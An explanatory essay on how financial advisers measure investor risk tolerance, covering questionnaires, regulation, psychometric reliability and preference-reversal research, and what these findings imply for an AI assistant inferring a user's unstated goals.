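# What research on investor risk profiling shows about inferring a user's unstated goals

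## What a suitability questionnaire measures and what an assistant has to infer

In investor risk profiling, a financial adviser works out how much investment risk suits a client. Advisers usually use a suitability questionnaire, a form that helps a financial firm judge which investments fit the client. It is mainly meant to measure risk tolerance, which is how much financial risk a person is willing to take. Psychologists built the first systematic measures of attitudes to risk in the late 1950s, as John Grable recounts in a chapter of Klement's collection *Risk Profiling and Tolerance* (2018), and practitioners and firms have since produced dozens of forms, perhaps hundreds. AI assistants face a related difficulty because they too act for people who have stated only part of what they want.

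### From a client's goals to a purchase

In *Investor Risk Profiling* (2015), the investment strategist Joachim Klement describes the standard process in five steps. The client and adviser define the goals, the client fills in a questionnaire, the adviser scores it, the score leads to an asset allocation (how much money goes into shares, bonds and cash), and the adviser buys the investments.

Klement discusses a client who expects to retire in ten years, wants a down payment for a house, and would like a cash reserve that lets her sleep at night. These goals are hard to work with because there are several of them, she may never have attached amounts or dates to them, and it is not easy to identify an investment that would help her sleep.

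Suppose her form is the six-question scoring sheet in *Investment Risk Profiling* (2020), a guide from CFA Institute, the professional association of investment analysts. The adviser scores each of her answers from 1 to 5. She says her willingness to take risk is low (2) and that she mostly wants safety (2). She reports moderate financial knowledge (3) and very little experience with investment products (2). She considers the stock market very risky (1), and she says she did nothing when her investments last lost money (3). Her total is 13, at the top of the guide's low band, which runs from 6 to 13. The guide counts 14 to 22 as moderate and 23 to 30 as high.

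To choose an allocation, the adviser considers this score alongside judgements of the return she needs to reach her goal and the loss her circumstances allow. If both are moderate, a score of 13 signals caution, and the adviser should talk with her before allocating anything. If she had called the market "somewhat risky" instead of "very risky", she would have scored 14, and the adviser could have gone straight to a portfolio with 30% to 70% in growth assets such as shares. Her answer to that question may partly reflect that week's news. Other forms would have asked her different questions, and Klement cites an audit of 131 American questionnaires in which the number of questions ranged from 1 to 49.

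### What the rules require

Firms take these steps partly because the law requires them to. In the European Union, Article 25 of the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II) requires a firm that gives investment advice or manages a portfolio to find out about the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation (including ability to bear losses) and investment objectives (including risk tolerance). The firm's recommendations must match both the client's risk tolerance and ability to bear losses. Before the transaction, the firm must also give the client a statement of how the advice meets the client's preferences and objectives.

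That text nearly changed in November 2026. A draft directive on investor protection would have amended MiFID II and several other laws; its compromise wording appears in the European Parliament's *Retail investment Strategy (MiFID II)* (2024). Parliament rejected the directive by 15 votes on 12 November, according to *Making investors out of Europeans* (2026), a statement from Renew Europe, the lead negotiator's political group. The existing Article 25 therefore stands.

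The American counterpart is Rule 2111 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers. The rule requires a broker to have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation suits the customer, based on a profile that includes the customer's age, other investments, financial situation, tax status, objectives, experience, time horizon, liquidity needs and risk tolerance. According to FINRA's *2111. Suitability*, since 30 June 2020 the rule has not applied to recommendations that fall under Regulation Best Interest, the federal standard for brokers who advise retail customers.

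Neither Article 25 nor Rule 2111 contains a method for measuring risk tolerance. FINRA acknowledges in its guidance that the rule does not define the term, but offers as a guideline a customer's "ability and willingness to lose some or all" of an investment in exchange for greater potential returns. This combines ability and willingness, which the European text treats separately. Firms may choose their own method and vocabulary. FINRA advises that a firm can ordinarily rely on the customer's answers unless the questions are so confusing or misleading that they taint the answers, the customer shows clear signs of diminished capacity, or something else suggests that the information is wrong. The firm should clarify what a customer intends if the customer's objectives look inconsistent, and a broker may not assume a fact that the customer declines to give.

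In 2014, ESMA advised the European Commission that firms should make "valid and reliable" assessments of the risk clients will take, and Klement expected this advice to become law. Yet in 2020, CFA Institute found that regulators had not historically prescribed standards of validity or reliability, so nearly every tool on the market complied by default.

### Willingness, circumstances and beliefs

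A questionnaire can mistakenly measure risk capacity or risk perception instead of risk tolerance. Risk capacity is how much a person can afford to lose, regardless of how they feel about it. In Klement's example, losing $10,000 might devastate a student and mean nothing to a millionaire, even if both are equally willing to take risks. Risk perception is how risky a person believes an investment to be at a given moment. Someone who refuses to buy shares after a crash may be as willing to take risks as before but believe that shares have become more dangerous.

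An adviser can calculate a client's risk capacity from accounts and dates, and can correct a mistaken perception of risk with information, but has to learn risk tolerance from the client. In CFA Institute's scheme, capacity is among the facts that limit how much risk the portfolio can take, and a client's enthusiasm can't raise that limit.

Typical questions mix these up. Grable examines five of the kind that advisory firms use. A question about when the client will start withdrawing money measures time horizon, and one about how quickly the client spends withdrawals measures spending. A third asks which investment the client prefers, from little fluctuation in value to large. Grable classes the answer as a preference, and the client may still be willing to accept more risk if the reward justifies it. A question about buying "a stock or mutual fund" on the word of "a coworker, friend, or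 family member" combines several questions in one. Only the fifth works reasonably well as a measure of tolerance. It asks what the client would do if shares lost 57% of their value, as they did between 2007 and 2009, though Grable sees little evidence that people forecast their own behaviour well. The six-question sheet has the same problem to a lesser degree. Only one of its questions asks directly about willingness, and the answer about how risky the market is, which is a perception, counts just as much towards the total.

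Researchers call any procedure that finds out what a person wants, by asking or by offering choices, elicitation. The simplest is a self-rating, in which people state how willing they are to take risks. In a choice task, people choose between gambles or investments, and the researcher calculates their risk tolerance from those choices. Field behaviour is what people do outside the study, such as owning shares or being self-employed. When a procedure relies on questions, wording or presentation alone can change the answers, which is called a framing effect. For example, people may answer differently when the same loss is shown as a percentage than when it is shown as a sum of money.

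### How to tell whether a measure is any good

Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that is not random error. Grable gives the example of an adviser who tests one client every year on a scale from 0 to 100 and gets 75, 71, 82, 69 and 75. The test has a reliability of 0.65, and scores in the general population have a standard deviation of 10 points. The typical error in a single score is then 10 × √(1 − 0.65), or about 6 points, and a 95% margin around 75 runs from 63 to 87. All five results fall within that range, so the adviser has no reason to think the client has changed. She also has little idea whether the client's true score is 65 or 85. Even with a reliability of 0.80, the range would still run from 66 to 84.

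Convergent validity is how closely different measures of the same thing agree. If an adviser ranks a hundred clients by self-rated risk tolerance and again by a choice task, the same people should be near the top of both lists. A form can be reliable and still fail this test, since a question about retirement dates will get steady answers year after year without measuring willingness to take risk.

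Predictive validity is how well a measure predicts real-world behaviour. In another of Grable's invented examples, a questionnaire sorts 100 clients into 50 with high risk tolerance and 50 with low, and then the market falls. Of the high scorers, 40 hold or buy more shares and 10 sell. Of the low scorers, 30 sell and 20 hold. The questionnaire has classified 70 clients correctly, compared with about 50 expected by chance. The correlation is roughly 0.41. Under the guidelines Grable cites, anything above 0.35 is useful, so a questionnaire can meet this modest standard while misclassifying three clients in ten.

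### What a misreading costs

In the textbook model of investing, as Klement notes, risk aversion alone decides how a client divides money between a safe asset and the market. The part that goes into shares or other risky assets is the risky share, here written w. The model assumes that the client values a portfolio by its expected gain minus a penalty for uncertainty:

value = w × μ − ½ × γ × w² × σ²

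Here μ is the expected excess return (what shares should earn beyond the safe asset), σ² is the variance of that return, and γ is the client's risk aversion, the inverse of risk tolerance. Moving a little more money into shares adds to the gain at the rate μ and to the penalty at the rate γ × w × σ². The best share is the one at which the two rates are equal:

w = μ / (γ × σ²)

The excess return is 5% a year, and the volatility (σ) is 18%, which gives a variance of 0.0324. The last column of the table applies the 57% fall of 2007 to 2009 and holds the safe asset's value constant.

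| Risk aversion γ | Risky share | Expected excess return of the whole portfolio | Loss if shares fall 57% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77% | 3.9% | 44% |
| 4 | 39% | 1.9% | 22% |
| 8 | 19% | 1.0% | 11% |

If the client's true γ is 4 and the adviser reads it as 2, she gets a risky share of 77%, twice what she should have. In the value equation with her own γ, the penalty at that share cancels the entire expected gain, so she would be just as well off with everything in the safe asset. If the adviser instead reads her γ as 8, she holds half the right share and still keeps three quarters of the benefit. Within this model, overstating a client's risk tolerance by a factor of two does four times as much damage as understating it by the same factor.

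A few answers can be enough to cause such an error. CFA Institute reproduces a choice task that first asks whether the client would risk losing a third of her income for a chance of doubling it. The next question raises the possible loss to half if she agrees and lowers it to a fifth if she declines. Assuming even odds and the usual utility function, someone exactly undecided about losing a third has a risk aversion (γ) of 2. The first answer alone therefore puts the client's risky share above or below 77%. If she declines the third and accepts the fifth, her share falls between 41% and 77%, a wide range for retirement savings.

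### The same problem in an ordinary request

A user asks an AI assistant to book a flight to Lisbon on Friday, returning on Sunday, for under 200 euros. Several flights qualify, and the cheapest lands at eleven at night. The user hasn't mentioned that she is going to her mother's birthday dinner, which starts at eight. Arriving by eight is a latent goal, which is something a user wants that is relevant to the task but unstated. The assistant can ask a clarifying question, which is a question asked before answering to learn what the user wants. A question about arrival times would have revealed this goal, but the assistant could equally have asked about luggage, seats, airports, refunds or connections. Most people would give up and book the flight themselves before answering ten such questions.

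The user is in much the same position as the investor. Each has a brief exchange with an agent and lives with the result of what the agent then does. The same confusions can arise. If the user accepts a flight with a forty-minute connection, she may not mind the risk of missing it (tolerance), she may have a free evening and lose nothing by arriving late (capacity), or she may wrongly believe that forty minutes is plenty (perception). An assistant that treats her mistaken belief as a preference will book her the wrong flight while following her instructions. The two problems coincide in robo-advice, which ESMA's *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* define as investment advice or portfolio management through an automated or semi-automated system that clients use directly.

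The largest difference between the two tasks is the number of goals. A questionnaire's designer knows in advance which quantity to look for, and the risky-share formula needs only one number from the client. An assistant booking a weekend in Lisbon has no list of the things that might matter to the user. Brokers are also not allowed to assume what a customer declines to disclose, whereas an assistant has to make some assumptions to finish a booking.

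The assistant also has the user's own language to work with. The user can mention the birthday unprompted, which a tick-box questionnaire would have missed. But a free-form remark has no scoring key and no earlier test-takers to compare it with, so the assistant has no ready equivalent of the error calculation that Grable's adviser made.

An assistant also has more frequent contact with its user. Grable's adviser collected five scores in five years, while an assistant in daily use could see dozens of its suggestions accepted, changed or cancelled. It can also learn sooner that it was wrong, because a missed dinner is obvious the same night, while an unsuitable portfolio may look fine until the market falls. Klement observes that clients tend not to notice poor suitability while their investments make money. Complaints to FINRA about unsuitable investments reached a record 2,473 after the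 financial crisis and had dropped to 1,283 in the first eleven months of 2014. The research on investors is therefore most relevant to requests dominated by a single trade-off, such as price against arrival time, and to assistants that know little of the user's history.

According to Klement, questionnaires typically explain less than 15% of the variation in investors' risky holdings. There are three competing explanations for this poor record. One is that risk tolerance is a stable trait that the forms measure badly, so better questions would recover it. Another is that people often have no settled preference to report and form one while they answer, so the wording helps to produce the result. The third is that people's choices reveal more about what they want than their answers do, so an adviser or an assistant should give more weight to their choices.

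## The view that risk tolerance is a stable trait, badly measured

The first explanation is that willingness to take financial risk is a lasting trait, much like extraversion, which the forms measure badly. Grable (2017) writes in *Financial Risk Tolerance* that few of the many tests on the market follow any recognised theory of testing. A client's mood or a noisy room adds some error to her answers, but he attributes most of the error to ambiguous questions. He also argues that a short form covering several subjects, like the six-question sheet, is likely to measure none of them accurately, since each gets only one or two questions.

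### A score is a true value plus error

Grable's standard is classical test theory, which treats every score as the sum of two parts:

observed score = true score + error

The true score is the average a person would get if she took the same test many times, without herself changing or remembering her earlier answers. Nobody can observe it. The theory assumes that errors average zero and are uncorrelated with the true score and with errors on other tests. The variance of scores across people then also splits into a true-score part and an error part, and reliability is the proportion that comes from true scores. Calculations with assumed figures show how much of the questionnaires' poor record could be due to error alone.

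The client who scored 13 on the six-question sheet was one point below the moderate band. If clients' scores have a standard deviation of 4 points and a reliability of 0.6, the typical error in one score is 4 × √(1 − 0.6), or about 2.5 points. The 95% margin is then about 5 points either way, from 8 to 18. With that much error, she would land in the moderate band about two times in five even if her true score were exactly 13.

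Error also hides connections between measures. Suppose that a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.6, a choice task has a reliability of 0.25, and the true values behind them have a correlation of 0.5. Random errors don't change how far the two sets of true values move together, but they do spread out the scores. On the choice task only a quarter of the variance is true, so the standard deviation of the scores is twice that of the true values. On the questionnaire it is 1.29 times as large. A correlation divides the shared movement by both spreads:

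observed correlation = 0.5 ÷ (2 × 1.29) = 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.25) ≈ 0.19

A correlation of 0.5 means that one measure explains 25% of the variance in the other. At 0.19 it explains less than 4%, so a researcher might reasonably conclude that the two are barely related.

The remedy is to ask more than once. Suppose that the choice task has four parallel items, which means that each reflects the same true value equally well and their errors are unrelated. Give each item a variance of 1, of which 0.25 is true and 0.75 is error. When the researcher adds the four scores, the true parts all point the same way, so their variance grows 16-fold, to 4. The errors partly cancel, so theirs grows only fourfold, to 3. The reliability of the total is 4 ÷ (4 + 3), or about 0.57. The general rule, known as the Spearman–Brown formula, gives the reliability of k parallel items that each have a reliability of r:

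reliability of the total = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The table applies it to items with a reliability of 0.25. The third column is for a scale with a standard deviation of 10 points. The last column repeats the earlier calculation, again with a questionnaire reliability of 0.6 and a true correlation of 0.5.

| Parallel items | Reliability | 95% margin around one score | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
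| 1 | 0.25 | ±17 points | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.57 | ±13 points | 0.29 |
| 7 | 0.70 | ±11 points | 0.32 |
| 12 | 0.80 | ±9 points | 0.35 |

The first few questions added to a risk-tolerance scale improve its reliability most. Grable cites an existing 15-question scale with a reliability of 0.71 that would need ten more questions to reach 0.80. He recommends that financial advisers use no scale with a reliability below 0.70 and distrust any claim that one to three questions are enough, although he concedes that clients get bored with long forms.

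The 0.70 minimum usually refers to Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that reflects how closely a person's answers to different questions agree on a single occasion. If a client is gloomy that day and answers every question more cautiously, her answers still agree with one another, so her gloom counts as part of her true score. To show that the trait lasts, researchers have to test the same people again later.

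### The search for a general factor

*Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest test of this kind. Psychologists in Basel and Berlin gave 1,507 healthy adults in their twenties and thirties 39 measures of risk taking in a single day. Twenty-two were self-ratings, from a general question about willingness to take risks to scales of thrill-seeking and impulsivity. Nine were choice tasks, such as lotteries and card games, most of them with real money at stake. The other eight asked about real-life behaviour such as smoking, drinking and gambling.

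If all 39 measures captured the same thing, a person who scored high on one should tend to score high on the rest. The average correlation was 0.20 among the self-ratings, 0.18 among the reports of behaviour, and only 0.08 among the choice tasks. When the researchers ranked everyone from most to least risk-taking on each choice task, the rankings agreed hardly better than random ones would have. Self-ratings had an average correlation of 0.06 with choice tasks and 0.13 with reported behaviour.

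The team then fitted a model that splits each score three ways:

score on one measure = general factor + factor for a particular area + remainder

The general factor, called R, captures what all the measures have in common. The area factors capture what remains in particular areas, such as investment, health or driving. R contributed substantially to many self-ratings and reports of behaviour but little or nothing to the choice tasks. The full model explained 31% of the variance in the scores, and R accounted for 61% of that explained variance.

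Six months later, 109 of the Berlin participants repeated all the measures. Their scores on R correlated at 0.85 with their earlier ones, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.79 to 0.90 for a group of that size. The average correlation between the two sessions was 0.68 for individual self-ratings and 0.46 for choice tasks.

Pooling many measures removes error, but that alone does not explain the 0.85 for R. Frey and colleagues also found a factor that pooled several lottery tasks, and it was not much more stable than the individual tasks. Pooling produces a stable score only if the items share something that lasts. This comparison is the best evidence in the study for a trait, though it comes from young adults, few of whom would have had retirement savings to invest.

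Defenders of the trait accept that people change. In *Risk Preference*, a companion article for economists, Mata, Frey and colleagues (2018) compare risk tolerance with intelligence, which suffers after a sleepless night and declines in some respects with age, while people largely keep their rank among others their age. They pooled earlier studies and found that scores taken five years apart correlated at about 0.5 for self-ratings and about 0.2 for choices between lotteries. Self-rated willingness to take risks also falls on average with age, which is compatible with a stable ranking. But a client's allocation depends on how much risk she will take, not on her rank among people her age, so a profile from her forties could mislead an adviser when she is 65, even if her rank has not changed.

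### Whether noise explains the disagreement

Self-ratings and choice tasks should agree if they measure the same trait. The easiest defence of the stable-trait view is that noise in the choice tasks hides the agreement, as in the calculation that turned a correlation of 0.5 into 0.19. Researchers can test this by reversing the calculation. Dividing 0.19 by √(0.6 × 0.25) gives about 0.5 again, provided that the two reliabilities are right. When Frey and colleagues corrected their correlations this way, the figures rose substantially, but the gap between self-ratings and choice tasks remained. The correction is also risky when measures are very unreliable. If a measure's true reliability is 0.25 but the researcher estimates it at 0.10, the corrected correlation is more than 50% too high.

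A more careful correction comes from Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*. They call it ORIV, short for obviously related instrumental variables, and it requires the researcher to measure each thing twice. Call the two versions of one measure X₁ and X₂, and the two versions of another Y₁ and Y₂. Each pair shares a true value but, by assumption, no error, so whatever X₁ and X₂ have in common must come from the true value. ORIV uses each version as a check on the other, combines all the pairings, and in effect calculates:

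corrected correlation = cov(X, Y) ÷ √(cov(X₁, X₂) × cov(Y₁, Y₂))

Here cov is covariance, the extent to which two sets of scores move together, and cov(X, Y) is averaged over the four pairings of an X measure with a Y measure. An ordinary correlation would have the full variances of X and Y under the root, including measurement error. ORIV replaces each with only the variance shared by the two measures of the same variable.

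Gillen and colleagues applied this correction to four methods of measuring risk tolerance in several hundred students at the California Institute of Technology. It substantially increased the correlations between the methods, as people who think risk tolerance is a stable but badly measured trait would predict.

Two of the three inventors of ORIV have since worked on a study that weakens the case considerably. Chapman, Ortoleva and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Qualitative Self-Assessments and Experimental Validation*, asked a representative sample of 1,950 Americans to rate their general willingness to take risks and to value lotteries for real money. Everyone did both twice. Random error made up about 18% of the variance in the self-rating and 25% in the lottery task, so by the earlier formula it could lower any real correlation by only about a fifth. After correction with ORIV, the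 self-rating and the lottery task had a correlation of 0.13. The self-rating correlated more strongly, at 0.19, with how much of a sum of money people gave to a stranger.

Noise can't account for a gap of that size, so anyone who believes in a single trait has to decide which kind of measure to trust. Frey and colleagues trust the self-ratings. They suggest that people rate themselves by recalling what they have done in everyday life, but may use a different strategy for each choice task. They also point to research on impulsivity, a related trait, in which self-ratings correlated at about 0.5 with the judgements of people who knew the participants, while choice tasks correlated at about 0.1. Chapman and colleagues treat paid choices as the standard and conclude that self-ratings mostly measure something else.

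Part of that something else may be a habit of answering. In the American data, people with lower scores on a test of reasoning were more likely to choose 0, 5 or 10 on the 11-point scale. Classical test theory handles such habits badly, because a person who always picks the middle makes the same mistake on every question and again six months later. Averaging her answers doesn't remove the mistake, and on a retest it looks like stability. The same is true of a man who has long thought of himself as a daredevil but lives cautiously. The link between R and smoking or gambling is some evidence that R reflects more than self-image, but participants reported those behaviours themselves, on the same day as they rated themselves. The retest shows that something in people's answers lasts, but not how much of it is willingness to take risk.

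### Separating the trait from circumstances and moods

The behavioural finance specialist Greg Davies gives the fullest version of the trait view for financial advice. In *New Vistas in Risk Profiling* (2017), he defines risk tolerance as an investor's stable, reasoned willingness to take risk over the long term. He separates it from risk capacity and from what he calls behavioural risk attitudes, the passing fears and enthusiasms that show up in what investors do.

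Davies explains the scheme with an imaginary investor called Christy, who has $1 million to invest for ten years. At first she needs none of the money, has no other assets or debts, and will not look at the portfolio until the ten years are up, so only her tolerance matters. Davies then supposes that she must spend all of it on a single purchase at the end. Her tolerance is unchanged, but her capacity falls towards zero as the date approaches, because a bad week in the market could leave her without enough for the purchase. The adviser knows the date, so can plan for this without asking her anything more.

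Next, suppose she has to withdraw $50,000 a year, which is 5% of the portfolio at the start. If she holds only shares and they lose 57%, as they did from 2007 to 2009, the same withdrawal takes almost 12% of what remains, and her capacity shrinks further. Her capacity would be greater if she could skip a withdrawal in a bad year. For the same reason, a vague plan to spend $500,000 on a second home in 12 years should hardly restrict her now, since she could buy a cheaper house, wait or drop the idea. Davies thinks that for most investors capacity limits risk far more often than tolerance does, and that the industry neglects capacity because it is harder to measure.

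Finally, Christy starts looking at her portfolio, and in a crash she wants to sell everything. Davies would not treat this as new evidence about her risk tolerance. He argues that most people who sell at the bottom still have enough money to wait but lose their nerve. The adviser's task is to "mitigate, not appease" such feelings, for example by reporting results over longer periods. But a small concession is sometimes worth making. Investing a lump sum in instalments is slightly inefficient in theory, but it may be the only way to get a nervous client to start.

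Davies regards tolerance as the easy part, so he recommends a simple, validated questionnaire at the start, repeated occasionally, and thinks most attempts at greater sophistication are a waste of effort. He has worked for a firm that sells profiling tools, so he has a commercial interest in the idea that a questionnaire can capture the trait. He also co-wrote two of the four works he cites as evidence that it is stable. He and Grable differ over how much measurement is enough. By Grable's standards, a simple scale might need 15 or 25 questions. In Frey and colleagues' data, the single general question about willingness to take risks had a correlation of 0.57 with R, so it captured about a third of the variance.

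A deeper problem is that Davies defines tolerance as the stable part of a person's attitude and assigns everything unstable to another category, so no amount of instability could count against the trait. If a client's answers change from year to year, Davies can always say that the questionnaire picked up her moods. The scheme also assumes that what a client writes on a form on a quiet afternoon reflects her real interests and that selling in a crash does not. That is often sensible, and Davies is right that what people do doesn't settle what they ought to do. But the assumption is a judgement about which of her preferences should take priority, and an adviser can't make that judgement by measuring reliability.

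### An assistant with a lasting profile

An AI assistant built on this view would keep a lasting profile of each user. For the woman flying to Lisbon, it might record how much she will usually pay to avoid a tight connection. It would ask several simple questions and average the answers, since a single answer is mostly noise if its reliability is 0.25. Spreading the questions over several conversations would work better than asking them all at once, because a bad mood in one sitting would affect every answer. Davies similarly recommends that advisers ask little at the outset and use each later contact for the few questions that would add most to the profile.

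His other two categories also apply here. If the assistant can see the user's calendar, it can work out for itself whether a late arrival would cause her any problems. If she misses a connection and writes from the airport that she never wants to change planes again, it should help her get home, but wait before making that a permanent rule.

The view is weakest when applied to individual decisions, because a general trait may reveal little about any one of them. The model explained 31% of the variance, and R accounted for 61% of that, or about 19% of the total. Predicting a person's score on a typical measure from her exact R would therefore give errors only about 10% smaller than guessing the average for everyone. Some of the remaining error comes from noise in the measures, so the true improvement is probably larger. But the area factors, including the one for investment, were also much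 less stable than R, so the part of the profile closest to an actual financial decision lasts least well. The trait reveals even less about what the traveller needs. A profile that correctly describes her as cautious might steer the assistant away from the forty-minute connection, but the assistant could still book her the flight that lands at eleven, three hours after her mother's dinner begins.

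## The view that preferences take shape while people answer

Averaging a client's answers helps only if they all measure the same quantity with some error. Many psychologists doubt that people have such a quantity in mind when a choice is unfamiliar. A woman who has never weighed the chance of losing a third of her savings against an extra 2% a year may have no settled view of how much risk the extra return is worth. She forms one when the adviser asks, basing it partly on the question itself.

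The psychologist Paul Slovic introduces this view in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) with a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." People who believe in a stable trait side with the first umpire, because they think there is a fact to report but that reports of it contain errors. Slovic thinks the evidence favours the third umpire's position, that people form their preferences as they answer.

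The idea is testable because standard economic theory assumes that a person's ranking of options doesn't depend on how the options are described or on the method of asking. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) challenged the first assumption in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. People reversed their choices about both money and human lives when the same problem was worded differently. Slovic and his colleague Sarah Lichtenstein had challenged the second assumption ten years earlier.

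### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In the experiments behind *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (1971), Lichtenstein and Slovic asked people to choose between two bets and later to put a price on each bet separately. They then repeated the work with gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, which they describe in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1973). One pair of bets from the casino, converted from chips into dollars, looked like this:

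| Bet | Chance of winning | Win | Otherwise lose | Expected gain | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-certain bet | 11 in 12 | $3.00 | $6.00 | $2.25 | $2.49 |
| Long shot | 2 in 12 | $19.75 | $1.25 | $2.25 | $7.83 |

The expected gains are equal, so in the textbook model, which penalises variance, a cautious person should both choose the near-certain bet and price it higher. The gamblers chose the two bets about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% asked more for the long shot, as did 87% of those who had chosen the near-certain bet. An adviser would judge this last group cautious from their choices but bold from their prices.

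This inconsistency can cost money. Suppose a gambler prefers the near-certain bet but values it at $2.50 and the long shot at $4. An experimenter sells her the long shot for $4, swaps it for the near-certain bet, which she prefers, and buys that back for $2.50. She has lost $1.50 without playing either bet, and the experimenter can repeat the trades.

Slovic attributes these reversals to people thinking differently when they choose and when they set prices. They attend mostly to the chance of winning when they choose. When they set a price, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it down for the odds and the possible loss, usually not far enough. Amounts of money also carry more weight when the answer must be an amount of money. When researchers replaced cash with prizes such as a dinner for two or a week's cinema pass, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Kim, Seligman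 and Kable tracked eye movements and found that people looked more at probabilities while choosing and more at amounts while bidding.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman identified the source of the inconsistency in 1990. In the example, the gambler's prices imply that she prefers the long shot to $3 in cash. If she takes the $3 when offered both, she has overpriced the long shot. Only about 10% of the reversals in their study came from circular preferences. The rest came from a mismatch between pricing and choosing, and overpricing the long shot accounted for nearly two thirds of all reversals.

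In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit preference reversals. They listed thirteen objections, including the possibility that people behave oddly around psychologists, but the reversals still occurred. Reversals also occur without gambling, in choices between a smaller, earlier payment and a larger, later one, which retirement savers also face. When people could have $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% chose the earlier payment, yet 75% put a higher cash value on the later one.

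Another experiment that Slovic reviews shows how large the gap can be. When people chose between two road-safety programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other participants saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Their figures implied that only 4% of them would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

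### One person under several methods

In *The risk elicitation puzzle*, Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017) compared six choice tasks that measure risk tolerance in 1,507 people, the same group in which Frey and colleagues found the general factor R. Holzmeister and Stefan (2020), in *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, note that people's choices varied substantially across the six methods even after Pedroni and colleagues allowed for measurement error and numerical skill. People also changed strategies between tasks, so someone whose choices fitted a particular theory of decision-making in one task might follow a different rule in the next. Pedroni and colleagues concluded that people may construct their risk preferences when a researcher elicits them, through mental processes that differ between methods.

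A person who appears cautious in one task and bold in another has not necessarily changed her preference. Suppose everyone is truly cautious, and each of six tasks wrongly classifies a person as bold three times in ten, at random. The chance of getting the same result in all six is 0.7⁶ + 0.3⁶, or about 12%, so nearly nine people in ten would switch at least once even though their preferences stayed the same. The better evidence that preferences take shape while people answer is that the tasks still disagreed after the corrections for error, and that people changed strategy.

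Holzmeister and Stefan gave 198 students in Innsbruck four tasks with real money. In one task, students collected boxes worth €0.50 each from a set of 100, knowing that one box hid a bomb that would wipe out their earnings if they collected it. In another, they picked one of six lotteries. The other two tasks were lists of paired choices. The researchers converted each student's choices in each task into a range of possible risk aversion and checked whether the ranges overlapped. On average, they overlapped for 2.8 of the six possible pairs of tasks, compared with 1.3 for simulated people who chose at random.

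Average risk aversion (γ) was 0.39 when students picked one lottery from six, and 0.84 when they chose repeatedly between a lottery and a sure sum. In the bomb task, someone with a γ of 0.39 would collect about 38 boxes, and someone with a γ of 0.84 about 14. In the textbook formula, the share of a portfolio held in risky assets is inversely proportional to γ, so a firm that switched from the first method to the second would more than halve the risky share it recommended to the same clients.

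The students had some sense of how much risk they were taking. After each task they rated how risky their decision had been, and the ratings rose and fell with the actual risk. Students who were better with numbers or understood the tasks better were no more consistent than the others. Holzmeister and Stefan therefore hesitate to call the behaviour inconsistent. They point out that testing whether preferences are stable requires assuming that the methods measure the same thing, and testing whether they do requires assuming that preferences are stable. A student might have one settled attitude to gambling and another to insurance.

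Still, about 72% of the students were risk-averse in all four tasks, and the results of every pair of tasks were positively correlated, with coefficients between 0.22 and 0.37. Most of these students seem to have leaned towards caution before anyone asked them, but the amount of caution, which is the figure an adviser needs, varied with the method.

### A loss of 10% and a loss of $1 million

Klement ran a similar test of a question that appears on many suitability questionnaires. He recruited 489 people online and randomly gave each of them one of three versions. In the first, they imagined investing half their savings in a stock that fell by 10% in a month. In the second, they imagined investing $100 and losing $10, and in the third, investing $10 million and losing $1 million. They could buy more, do nothing or sell. Each version also covered falls of 30% and 50% and a rise of 10%.

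Selling was typically about a third more common in the $10 million version than in the percentage version. That difference remained after Klement controlled for age, gender, income and education, but the difference between the $100 and percentage versions was no longer statistically significant. He concludes that people react more emotionally to losses when the sums are large. The American questionnaires in the audit he cites used only percentages or small sums, so he thinks they probably make clients look bolder than they are.

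The experiment is weak evidence for constructed preferences, because the amount at stake changed along with the wording. For a participant with $20,000 in savings, a $100 investment is half of 1% of her money, while the percentage version puts $10,000 at risk. If she imagines having $10 million in one stock on top of her savings, that stock makes up 99.8% of her wealth, and selling some of it would be sensible whatever her risk tolerance. A person with fixed preferences could therefore answer all three versions differently.

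The comparison between the other two versions is also flawed, because half a person's savings is usually much more than $100. The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the groups responded alike. If each group had about 163 people and roughly 30% of them sold, the margin of error on the difference would be about 10 percentage points. A fair test of wording would tell everyone that they had $20,000 invested, then tell half of them that it had fallen by 10% and the other half by $2,000. Klement's practical advice still holds despite these objections, because a client's reaction to a loss is easier to interpret when the question uses her own money.

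### Whether hard questions explain the results

The main rival explanation is that people do have preferences, but the questions are so hard that they make mistakes or take shortcuts. In 2023, Enke and Graeber developed one version based on "cognitive uncertainty", a person's doubt about whether she has picked the best answer for herself. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) summarises their findings as showing that unsure people's answers drift towards an intermediate default. Later researchers found similar drift across more than 30 experiments.

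A simple formula shows how this could pass for a preference:

answer = λ × true value + (1 − λ) × default

Here λ is the weight a person gives to her own calculation, and the remaining weight goes to a default value. Suppose she is indifferent to risk, so a 10% chance of $25 is worth $2.50 to her and a 90% chance is worth $22.50. If her default is the midpoint, $12.50, and λ is 0.7, she prices the first at $5.50 and the second at $19.50. She appears risk-seeking when the chance of winning is low and risk-averse when it is high, even though she is indifferent to risk.

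The same drift could produce preference reversals. The midpoint between the two outcomes is a gain of $9.25 for the casino long shot and a loss of $1.50 for the near-certain bet. Gamblers whose prices drifted towards these midpoints would overprice the long shot and underprice the near-certain bet.

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, devised a direct test. He showed people 100 boxes, for example 90 containing $25 and 10 containing nothing, and asked what the set was worth to them. In the lottery version, they would receive the contents of one random box. In the riskless version, which he calls a mirror, they would receive the average of all 100, here $22.50 for certain. Any answer other than $22.50 for this mirror is therefore a mistake.

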